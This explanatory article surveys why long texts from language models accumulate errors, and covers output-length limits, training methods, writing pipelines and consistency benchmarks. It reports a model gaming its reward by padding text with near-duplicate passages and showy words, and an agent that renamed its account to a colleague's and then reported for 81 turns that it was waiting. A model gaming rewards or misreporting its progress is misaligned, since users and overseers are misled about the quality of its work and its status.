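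Reasoning also greatly extended what a model could do in a single response. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion weights, could not reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary. With it, at a required success rate of 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. From these figures, the formula gives an error rate of about 1 in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and 1 in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their step accuracies, 99.99% and 99.81%, would look the same on most tests, but GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps. LeCun had expected that planning an answer first would require a very different kind of system, but these models reason one token at a time, in the same loop that produces their answers.

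Adding numbers differs from writing a report because each step in the addition has one right answer, while a report has many acceptable next sentences. Measuring the length of an unbroken run also gives no credit for mistakes that the model later corrects. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also read records of failed runs on three more realistic tests of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that it is hard to determine objectively which steps in such runs are correct.

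### Bounded scores and unbounded lengths

A success rate can't exceed 100%, but task length has no maximum. Fogelson and colleagues examine how this affects the gap between expensive and cheap models. If one model errs in 1 step of 1,000 and another in 1 of 10,000, they complete a ten-step task 99.0% and 99.9% of the time, a difference few users would notice. But the first model's success rate falls to 50% at 693 steps, and the second's at 6,931.

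The paper proves that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer whose computing power grows slowly eventually catches up with one whose computing power grows exponentially faster. Length at a fixed success rate has no such limit. It is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate per step, which falls as a power law as computing power increases. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, achievable length should too, and the developer whose computing power grows faster should stay ahead.

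Their example is two software engineers who use AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, while the other wants to hand over the longest possible task. Among writers, someone who accepts email suggestions is like the first engineer, and someone who orders a whole book is like the second. But the mathematics describes the long run, and its treatment of length relies on Sinha and colleagues' assumption that steps are independent, which their own experiment contradicts.

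### Errors of unequal weight

The assumption that every token is equally risky is doubtful as well. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small share of "key tokens" carries most of the risk, because the rest of the text depends on them. With k key tokens among n, the formula becomes

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

As an illustration, if every token in a 1,000-token text had a 1% error rate, the text would almost never be correct. If only 20 tokens had that error rate and the rest had one of 1 in 100,000, it would be correct about 81% of the time. The paper predicts that k, the number of key tokens, will grow more slowly than the text, and most of its case for optimism about long outputs depends on this. That seems plausible for a story, in which a few early choices fix the characters and the plot. A market report may add new names, dates and figures on every page,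 so k could well grow in proportion to its length.

Many errors also do little damage. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable if it is close enough to the correct one, within a set tolerance. This helps more with long texts if the number of errors allowed grows with length. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 steps, a text of 1,000 steps has no errors 37% of the time and at most two errors 92% of the time. At 10,000 steps, the chance of at most two errors is only 0.3%. But if the reader accepts two errors per 1,000 steps, or 20 in the longer text, the chance of staying within that limit is 99.8%. Readers treat typing errors roughly this way, but even one contradiction in a contract may be too many, however long the contract is.

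### Whether models recover

The most important assumption is that a model never recovers from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* explicitly assumes that later tokens never bring a text closer to the correct one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* objected that models which reason in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls again, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. Since the generation loop can't change earlier tokens, a correction has to come later in the text, in hidden reasoning before the final version, or in a second draft.

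Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step a text on track has a probability e of going off, and a text off track has a probability r of coming back. In the long run the share of time on track settles at

r / (e + r)

With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10% per token, the chance that the model is on track at the end of the text is about 91%, whether the text has 1,000 tokens or a million. Miranda writes that the algebra in LeCun's argument is right, and that the open question is whether its assumptions describe the systems people use. Miranda's post proposes measuring this but reports no results.

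Failed runs of AI agents give some idea of what prevents recovery from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 such runs. The first error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, and in the rest the agents' responses did not remove the error.

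In the paper's opening example, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Because the study includes only runs that failed, it can't show how often agents recover and go on to succeed. The study also relied on a language model for annotation. Still, the agents often had the information they needed to correct their errors and didn't use it.

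### What an outside checker changes

A checker that reliably rejects wrong steps makes it much easier to recover from errors. A program can discard a rejected step and have the model try again, so an error takes extra time to fix but doesn't spoil the steps after it. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, has such a checker. It is a small part of Lean called the kernel, which tests whether each step follows from the ones before it and from basic axioms.

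On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. If each line were a step and no error could be corrected, an even chance of getting the whole proof right would require an error rate below about one in 25 million lines. The Hindustan Times explained in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* that the proof is too long for any human to check.

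Computers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four tests, all of which the proof passed:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
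4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Using several checkers matters because Lean has had bugs, and separately written programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

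The Riemann proof shows that a model can contribute to a correct text of enormous length. It is much weaker evidence about Claude's error rate, since a finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed. A correct text can also be hard to follow. Two days after the release, ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understood the proof yet.

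The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 were long in total, but they were separate papers, so an error in one did not have to spread to the others. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. A wrong plus or minus sign can be a single token, but this error was serious enough for whole papers to be withdrawn. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only errors found within a day. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

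### Why prose has no such checker

Lean can check a proof because the goal has one exact statement, every term has a fixed meaning and the rules for getting from one line to the next are complete. A report on a company has none of these. Many reports would be acceptable, and careful readers may disagree about whether a given one is fair or leaves out something important. Its claims also depend on facts outside the text, so a conclusion can follow logically from a sales figure and still be false because the figure is wrong.

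Even a plain contradiction is hard for a program to confirm. In the earlier example of a report that gives two founding years for one company, a program can flag the dates. But the company may have started trading in 1987 and registered in 1991, in which case only the wording needs fixing. If one date is wrong, a reader can't tell which from the text alone. In the tests of long documents described later, such consistency errors increase with length.

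Programs can check parts of a report, such as whether the sums in a table are right, whether a quotation appears in its source and whether a web link works. A developer can ask a second language model to review the rest. That model may well catch mistakes, but it is the same kind of statistical system as the one that wrote the draft and can miss the same errors, whereas Lean's kernel works in an entirely different way from the model that wrote the proof.

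## Experiments on what limits a model's output length

In 2024, models usually stopped writing long before accumulated errors could ruin the text. Models that could read more than 100,000 tokens stopped at about 2,000 words, even when the user asked for 10,000. This was largely because developers had fine-tuned them on examples that were too short, and adding a few thousand longer ones immediately raised the limit.

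### The 2,000-word ceiling

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, tested how much text four commercial and four open models would write. They used eight writing requests, four in English and four in Chinese, including one for an article on the history of the Roman Empire, and asked for six lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. No model averaged much more than 2,000 words at any requested length. The researchers set the maximum output as high as each provider allowed and no response reached it, so providers' limits were not the reason. Requests for more than 10,000 words often produced shorter texts because the models refused more of them.

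The models had seen plenty of long texts in pretraining, so fine-tuning was the more likely cause. Developers had fine-tuned models to read long documents and answer briefly. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) report in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* that in one dataset of this kind, LongAlign-10k, inputs average 12,134 words and outputs average 169. They also counted 104 papers on long texts at six leading AI conferences in 2024, only two of which dealt with long outputs.

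### Varying the longest example

To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues started with 180,000 chat examples, each a request with a response. They made three training sets by removing examples with responses longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. Then they fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, a pretrained model with 9 billion weights, separately on each set and asked the resulting models for texts of up to 4,000 words.

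| Longest response allowed in training | Share of examples kept | Longest output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The 1,000-word and 2,000-word sets differ by only about 3,400 of the 180,000 examples, yet the longest output doubled, so the amount of training data can't explain the increase. The 500-word result is less clear because that filter removed more than a quarter of the examples.

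The end marker probably causes the effect, because fine-tuning makes the marker likely at the lengths where training responses end. If no example continues past 1,000 words, fine-tuning doesn't train the model to continue beyond that length. This explanation is an inference, because the experiment measured output lengths but not the marker's probability.

The result also explains why so many models had the same length limit. Many developers built fine-tuning sets from the outputs of existing models, which stopped at around 2,000 words. A new model trained on those outputs inherited the limit, and training a model on its own responses couldn't raise it.

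### AgentWrite

The researchers needed long examples from models that wrote only short texts. They built AgentWrite, a writing pipeline that keeps each part of a document within the length a model can already manage. It has three steps:

1. Plan. The program sends the user's request to a model and asks for a list of parts. Each part has a main point and a target of 200 to 1,000 words.
2. Write. The program requests the parts one at a time, in order. For each part, the model receives the original request, the whole plan and all the text so far.
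3. Join. The program puts the parts together.

A 10,000-word report therefore needs between 10 and 50 parts. Suppose a town council wants a report on whether to replace its sea wall. The plan might look like this:

| Part | Main point | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The decision before the council | 500 |
| 2 | The town and its coast | 800 |
| 3 | Floods since 1950 | 900 |
| 4 | Condition of the present wall | 900 |
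| 5 | Forecasts of sea level | 1,000 |
| 6 | First option: repair the wall | 900 |
| 7 | Second option: build a higher one | 1,000 |
| 8 | Third option: restore the salt marsh | 1,000 |
| 9 | Costs and who would pay | 1,000 |
| 10 | Effects on residents and the harbour | 800 |
| 11 | Comparison of the options | 800 |
| 12 | Recommendation and timetable | 400 |

This report takes 13 calls to the model, one for the plan and one for each of the 12 parts. When the model writes part 9, it can see the first 7,000 words, so the costs it gives can match the options it has already described. But the pipeline never revises earlier parts. Part 1 can pose the question but can't summarise the findings, because there aren't any yet. If writing part 9 reveals that part 6 described the repairs wrongly, part 6 stays as it is.

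AgentWrite raised the longest output of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. Quality ratings barely changed overall, though coherence and clarity fell by about 2%. Some texts repeated earlier paragraphs or kept summarising what came before. Bai and colleagues also tried writing all the parts at the same time, so that no call to the model included the text of the other parts. This was faster, but coherence fell by 6%.

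### What 6,000 long examples did

To make training data, the researchers then chose 6,000 user requests that called for more than 2,000 words, half mostly in Chinese and half mostly in English. GPT-4o wrote the responses through the AgentWrite pipeline, at lengths from 2,000 to 32,000 words. The team mixed these with the 180,000 ordinary chat examples and fine-tuned two models, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on one machine with eight AI chips.

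Training also had to weigh long responses differently. Averaging the penalty within each response first makes a token in a 10,000-token response count only a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token response. Averaging over all tokens together gives each token the same weight, and this worked better for long outputs.

After this training, both models could write 10,000 to 20,000 words in one response without a pipeline, although neither had been given more parameters or pretrained again. The long examples, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, raised the maximum length at least fivefold. Output length can therefore jump without any general gain in ability, so a graph of the longest text models wrote each year would partly reflect what developers put into their training data.

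The limit on output length had risen, but the models still stopped short of 20,000 words. Fewer than 100 of the new examples reached that length.

Even 6,000 examples were more than necessary. In *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that 71% of the requests in the set didn't state a length. In others, the response was far from the length requested, such as 16,199 words for a 50,000-word love story. Removing both kinds left 666 examples. Fine-tuning GLM-4-9B on these and some ordinary chat data gave nearly the same score as the original method, with less than 4% of the training. Less training was needed partly because they started with a version of the model that could already chat.

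### Where the training-data explanation falls short

The longest training example seems to limit a model's output length, but adding long examples doesn't always lead to longer outputs. Bai and colleagues also took 6,000 existing texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data and had a model invent a request for each. A model fine-tuned on these pairs was no better at meeting requests for long texts, and it followed length instructions slightly worse than a model trained without added long examples. The researchers blame messy web text and invented requests that differed from what users really ask for.

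A model that can write 10,000 words may not do so reliably. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran each request five times and compared the lengths of the outputs. For LongWriter-8B, the Llama model fine-tuned on the 6,000 examples, the standard deviation reached 103% of the average length. If the average were 5,000 words, the typical deviation would be more than 5,000 words.

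The same paper shows a way to change output length without further training. The researchers adjusted the scores of candidate tokens during generation to suppress those linked to known failures. Average output became about two and a half times as long, and variation in length fell by 69%. Most of the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025.

### Training with rewards

A model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's long texts also learns GPT-4o's habits. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, avoided such examples and used reinforcement learning. They began with Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights, and continued its pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books. The model then wrote several responses to each request and received three scores for each response:

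- Length. A second model estimates a suitable range of words for the request. A response within the range scores 1, and a shorter one scores its length divided by the lower limit. For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, so a response of 1,350 words scores 0.5. Above the range, the score falls steadily to zero at a fixed maximum.
- Writing. A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of texts, rates qualities such as fluency and coherence.
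- Format. The response must contain one section of reasoning followed by one answer, and repeated content lowers the score.

The three scores have different scales, so the program compares each one with the scores of the other responses to the same request:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

It averages the three advantages, and training makes responses with a high average more likely. Without this step, the score with the widest range could dominate the others.

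Training took 150 steps on 64 AI chips. Responses were limited to 14,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 words, including the reasoning. The experiment therefore aimed to improve texts of up to several thousand words and didn't test whether training with rewards can teach a model to write a book.

Wu and colleagues compared the two training methods on 100 writing requests, using the Elo rating system from chess. With the extra pretraining, the reward-trained model scored 1,447 and a model fine-tuned on long examples scored 971. Under the usual Elo formula, the judge would prefer the reward-trained model's writing about 94% of the time. Without the extra pretraining, the scores were 1,221 and 964.

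This result depended on the model reasoning before it wrote. When it had to answer directly, reward training reached only 668, well below fine-tuning on long examples. Bai and colleagues had tried teaching a model to plan first, by putting AgentWrite's plan at the start of each training response, but saw no real benefit. The results may differ because reward training favours plans that lead to better texts, while fine-tuning only teaches the model to imitate the plans in its training data.

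The Elo scores may overstate the quality of the reward-trained model. Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, and the researchers had also built their writing reward model from it, so training may have taught the writing model to produce text that this judge rates highly. But with GPT-4.1, from a different company, as the judge, the reward-trained model still had a win rate of at least 62% against each of the six rivals it was compared with. Three human annotators also favoured it over two of those rivals.

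Reward training also taught the model ways to raise its reward without improving the text. It padded texts with slightly altered copies of earlier passages, which the repetition check didn't detect. It opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning", and it added sophisticated words that the reward model scored highly even where they contributed nothing. The rewards didn't measure factual accuracy in any detail, which matters more for a report than for a story.

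### How much a good outline helps

Pipelines can lengthen a text without training, and most start from an outline. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, tested whether better outlines lead to better texts. The study compared four outline-based pipelines with three simpler methods, including a single plain request, and used the same model for all seven.

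SuperWriter, a pipeline that sets a word target for each paragraph, produced the best outlines, averaging 4.36 out of 5 against 2.76 for the plain request. Scores for the finished texts were much closer. SuperWriter scored 6.5 out of 10 to the plain request's 6.1 under one scoring scheme, and 6.6 to 6.7 under another. Correlations between matching outline and text scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Outlines had a clearer effect on length. For whole books, the plain request averaged about 10,600 characters, while StoryWriter, which plans a story as a set of events, averaged 28,300.

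This evidence is weak because Song scored texts from only six samples, and the model that wrote them also graded them. The methods worked from existing texts instead of planning new ones, and SuperWriter ran without its revision stage. The outlines from one pipeline, CogWriter, also rank second of seven in the paper's main results but last in its appendix.

### Keeping a record of the story

An outline can't include details that the model invents while writing. If the model gives a character a birthday in chapter 3, it has to keep the same date in chapter 30. AgentWrite handles this by having the model reread everything it has written before each new part, so the amount of reading grows much faster than the text. For the sea-wall report, the model would read a total of 55,600 words of its own text to write 10,000. For a 100,000-word book with parts of similar size, it would read about 6 million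 words, more than a hundred times as much for ten times the length.

A rolling summary is cheaper. After each chapter, the model rewrites a summary of the story so far, and the next chapter relies on that summary and the outline. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, compared this method with NSTAgent, a pipeline that replaces the summary with a structured record. The record has three kinds of entry:

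- Character states give each character's location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition.
- Past events are those that could affect the later plot and aren't already in the outline.
- Future requirements are things the story still owes the reader, such as the answer to a mystery or a promised confrontation.

NSTAgent writes an outline and then leaves it unchanged. For each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the outline and the record, but none of the earlier chapters. It can search those chapters or reread one when it needs an exact detail. The program rejects a chapter whose length is more than 20% off target. After the program accepts a chapter, the model updates the affected entries in the record and removes any requirements the chapter has met.

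The researchers tested two 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, on up to 100 story requests. A judge model counted contradictions and other consistency errors per 10,000 words:

| Story length (words) | DeepSeek, summary | DeepSeek, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
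| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

At 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well with a summary as with the record. At 100,000 words, the record reduced errors by 23% for that model and by 39% for DeepSeek. The error counts are rough because the judge reported contradictions in one in six of 24 inserted test passages that had none, and it often listed a single error several times. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the totals because both used the same judge and outlines.

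Wan and Chen traced some of the errors to their source. In one story written with a summary, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. A later version of the summary gives the year as "approximately 1963", and near the end of the book her date of birth is 6 February 1963. With the record, her stated birth year stayed the same in every later update.

A record can also preserve a mistake. In another NSTAgent story, a character introduced in the first chapter as Bishop Armitage was called Bishop Haldane in the fifth. The model entered the new name in the record, and later chapters used it. NSTAgent has a tool for correcting earlier chapters, but the models used it at most about twice per story on average, and no step compares new entries with the earlier text.

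Both the record and the ability to look back helped reduce errors. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek, errors rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the record and to 9.8 when the model couldn't search, reread or correct earlier chapters.

The experiment also included stories written in a single call. 21% of DeepSeek's first attempts at 10,000 words came within 20% of that length, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Each call had a limit of 32,768 tokens, including reasoning, which may have cut some attempts short. Even so, some models in 2026 still could not reliably reach a requested length in one response.

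### Costs and failures of each route

| Route | Cost | Texts it suits | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on long examples | Hundreds to thousands of examples and a short training run; then one call per text | Articles and reports no longer than the examples | Unpredictable length; habits copied from the model that wrote the examples |
| Training with rewards | 64 AI chips and a reward model; then one call per text | Texts of several thousand words that people can compare more easily than define | Padding, stock openings, showy vocabulary |
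| Outline, rereading all earlier text | No training; reading grows with the square of the length | Reports of up to about 20,000 words with parts that can be planned in advance | Repetition, too many summaries, no revision |
| Outline and rolling summary | No training; $1.39 for a 100,000-word story | Shorter stories by a strong model | Names, dates and promises drift |
| Outline and structured record | No training; $1.32 for a 100,000-word story | Long fiction | A wrong entry spreads to later chapters |

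The two prices are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at off-peak rates. The record story's price depends on a discount for text the provider has recently processed, without which it would cost $2.28. A 10,000-word story cost 2 cents in a single call and 17 cents with NSTAgent, so a pipeline makes little financial sense at lengths a model can reach by itself.

When a model writes a long text in a single response, it can drift from the plan by leaving out whole sections. He and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, for a text in 100 sections and got seven on average, with about 960 words in total. A pipeline requests each part separately, so no part is missing, but the content can still drift from the plan. In one story written with a rolling summary, the villains vow to lie in wait for the heroes and then never reappear. NSTAgent's list of future requirements is meant to prevent this, and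 in its version of the same story, the model had resolved all 16 requirements by the last chapter.

Wan and Chen tested only fiction. A similar record for a report would have to hold figures, definitions and sources instead of characters and promises, and a wrong sales figure in it could spread through the document as the bishop's name did. The researchers also combined the routes by using rewards to train a small model to write chapters and update the record. Its errors fell by about a fifth in 48 training steps, but the test covered only 20 stories of 10,000 words.

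## Tests of long documents for consistency, quality and factual accuracy

A pipeline can write a 100,000-word story for a dollar or two, but a person needs about seven hours to read it. Most tests of long documents therefore use a judge model, a language model that grades the output of other models. A judge model can score thousands of stories, but the scores depend on the judge as well as on the pipeline.

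### HelloBench: asking for more words

*HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024) contains 647 requests that call for long answers, including questions from Quora, documents to summarise and stories to continue. When told only that the text should be long enough to explore the topic thoroughly, most models wrote around 1,000 words.

The researchers then set minimum lengths for one group of tasks that included stories, essays and screenplays. Only three of the nine models tested ever averaged more than 3,000 words: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two models trained specifically for long output. Scores run from −300 to 100, and any score above zero is acceptable.

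| Minimum length requested | GPT-4o: words (score) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: words (score) | LongWriter-GLM4-9B: words (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,121 (48) | 941 (41) | 3,035 (35) |
| 2,000 | 1,636 (7) | 2,380 (40) | 3,351 (7) |
| 4,000 | 1,949 (−18) | 3,846 (33) | 5,279 (9) |
| 8,000 | 1,613 (−78) | 5,471 (19) | 8,037 (−3) |
| 16,000 | 1,368 (−137) | 5,549 (−25) | 10,010 (−10) |

GPT-4o's texts were only slightly longer with a 16,000-word minimum than with none, and its score fell by 184 points. Much of the drop was probably due to the missing words rather than worse prose. Some models refused the task. Yi-Large, a Chinese model, replied that it couldn't write a 16,000-word story and offered an outline and an opening instead.

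The ability to read long texts didn't carry over to writing them. HelloBench included three pairs of models in which one version had a larger context window. In each pair, the version that could read more had the lower average score.

In HelloBench, GPT-4o scores each text by answering four to six questions about it, such as whether it meets a particular requirement. The questions are weighted using five human annotators' ratings of a sample of texts. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.08 when GPT-4o was asked directly for an overall score. The comparison used summaries averaging a few hundred words, so it is weak evidence of how well the method grades a 10,000-word text.

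### VOLTBench: up to 500 chapters

In VOLTBench, the benchmark that He and colleagues used to measure how much output length varies, models must write documents of 5 to 500 chapters and up to about 100,000 words. The tasks include writing novels, diaries, company profiles and libraries of Python functions, in English and Chinese.

Models failed about half of the requests for up to 50 sections, and none completed a longer one. Some stopped early and closed with a line expressing hope that the sections were helpful. Others wrote the first few sections and skipped to the last. Some requests also set requirements for particular chapters, such as a keyword to include or a letter for the first word to start with. In the 500-chapter version, 100 chapters had such requirements, and no model met them in more than 40.

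To look for a cause, He and colleagues tracked attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. They had two small Qwen2.5 models write a diary with 40 sections. Attention to the instructions rose each time a model began a new section. In the smaller model, it fell almost to zero after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. In the larger model, it peaked unusually high just before the model skipped to the final section. The researchers treat this as a correlation, not proof of the cause.

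VOLTBench also shows how a single score can mislead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output length varied little across five runs of a request for 100 chapters, with a standard deviation of 1.9% of the average, because the model stopped after two chapters and about 176 words every time. DeepSeek-R1 got the highest content score for stories, 93%, although it wrote only about four of the 100 chapters. LongWriter-8B got the lowest, 67%, after writing 45 chapters.

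These 2024 and 2025 models had to write everything in one response. Pipelines avoid the skipping, and by September 2026 they were producing 40-chapter stories. Tests of these stories need to check whether the chapters are consistent with one another.

### ConStory-Bench: counting contradictions

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench to measure this. It has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The prompts ask a model to invent a story from a brief premise (751 prompts), continue an opening (432), expand an outline (422) or fill in the middle between a set beginning and end (395). In one prompt, the manager of a pizza shop in rural Alaska makes a late delivery and runs into a bull moose.

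The benchmark sorts errors into 19 types:

| Category | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates; conflicting durations; someone in two places at once; effects without causes; broken causal logic; abandoned plot elements |
| Characters | False or missing memories; knowledge a character couldn't have; unexplained changes in skill; forgotten abilities |
| World and setting | Broken rules of the story's world; broken social norms without consequences; shifting geography |
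| Facts and details | Changes in appearance; changes of name; numbers that don't match |
| Narration and style | Shifts in point of view; shifts in tone; shifts in style |

The checking program uses OpenAI's o4-mini as its judge and works in four stages:

1. The judge scans the story for each of the five categories and extracts passages that might conflict with others.
2. It compares the extracted passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
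3. For each contradiction, it records the two quotations, the type of error and its reasoning.
4. The program saves all this with the exact position of each quotation, so that a person can look it up.

In one story, a patient's name is Michael Johnson in the hospital file but Robert Wilson on the identity card. In another, set in Victorian London, Lady Emily takes out an iPhone to text a friend. The checker can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate contradiction, such as a lie that the plot later exposes.

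The main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged over a model's stories:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average story length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 |
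| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 |

At these rates, the checker would report about one error per 88,000 words written by GPT-5 and about one per 19,000 words written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most common errors were in facts and details, and in timelines. Most models made more errors when they had to invent a story from a premise than when the prompt supplied more of the story.

GPT-4o's rate comes from stories about an eighth as long as requested, so it doesn't show how that model would do at full length. To deal with such differences, Li and colleagues also rank the models on each prompt by

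score = words / (1 + errors)

This measure gives stories higher scores just for being longer. A 10,000-word story with one error scores 5,000 and ranks above a flawless story of 4,500 words. LongWriter-Zero, the model trained with rewards, ranks ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on this measure even though its error rate is more than twice as high.

Errors rose roughly in line with length, with a correlation of 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stories usually established a fact in the first 15% to 30% of the text, and the paper places most contradictions between 40% and 60%. Its averages for individual types of contradiction tend to be slightly earlier, mostly between 34% and 49%.

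The distance between a fact and its contradiction depends on the type of error. For errors in dates and geography, it averages about 30% of the story's length, or 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. For confusions of point of view, it is only about 5%. A program could therefore catch many point-of-view errors by checking one page at a time, but it would have to look back several pages to catch a wrong date.

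Some errors also leave a trace in the model's probabilities. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, is zero when one token is certain and rises as more tokens become plausible. In two Qwen3 models, passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole. A program that writes stories can't withhold text at such points, as Smart Compose can, but a pipeline could check high-entropy passages against earlier chapters.

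### An illustration: from 10,000 words to a whole book

Suppose that errors occur independently and at a constant rate per 10,000 words. The probability that a text of L words has none is then

P(no errors) = exp(−rate × L / 10,000)

This is the compounding-error formula with words in place of steps. The table applies it to three rates from ConStory-Bench. The results are illustrative, since the benchmark didn't test these models on whole books.

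| Model | Rate | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | Length with an even chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 89% | 57% | 32% | 61,000 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 74% | 22% | 5% | 23,000 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 59% | 7% | under 1% | 13,000 words |

Two models that both seem fairly reliable at 10,000 words differ widely in reliability at 100,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and they aren't fully. In ConStory-Bench, stories with errors of fact also tended to have errors of character and setting. If errors cluster in some stories, more stories are free of errors than the formula predicts for the same average number of errors. The formula also assumes a constant error rate, but the rate may rise as a story gets longer, because each new chapter has more earlier text to contradict.

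The largest uncertainty is the error rate. To test their checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors in total. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. If it performs the same way on ordinary stories, the true error rates are about 1.6 times the published ones. GPT-5's chance of writing a 100,000-word book without errors would then be 16%, not 32%.

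Two professional web novelists did the same job and found only about 14% of the errors on average. The paper concludes that the checker is more reliable than human experts. But the novelists earned $1 per story and checked all 200 in two days, which is less than five minutes per story if they worked eight hours a day. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many errors a careful editor would find.

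### A different judge, a different error rate

Wan and Chen tested newer models using the same 19 error types, but with revised instructions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. For stories of about 10,000 words written in a single call, they report 6.2 errors per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures count each type of error at most once per story, as ConStory-Bench's code does. Counting every reported contradiction raises them to 9.3 and 8.0.

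Taken at face value, these figures mean that GPT-5.6 Luna makes almost 50 times as many errors as GPT-5, which is very unlikely. A better comparison uses the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the original ConStory-Bench procedure and reported 1.07 errors per 10,000 words, about a sixth of Wan and Chen's figure. They used only 20 stories, which were shorter, but differences in the judge and its instructions probably explain most of the gap. The formula gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash a 0.2% chance of writing a 10,000-word story without errors at Wan and Chen's rate, and a 34% chance at the *ConWriter* rate.

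*ConWriter* also reports results for other recent models on stories with a target of 3,000 words. GPT-5.4-nano had no errors and Qwen3.5-Plus had 0.17 per 10,000 words. GPT-5 had 0.31, nearly three times its rate on the full benchmark, but this came from two errors in 20 stories, so the differences between these models could easily be luck. None of these tests includes the strongest models from the last few months of 2026.

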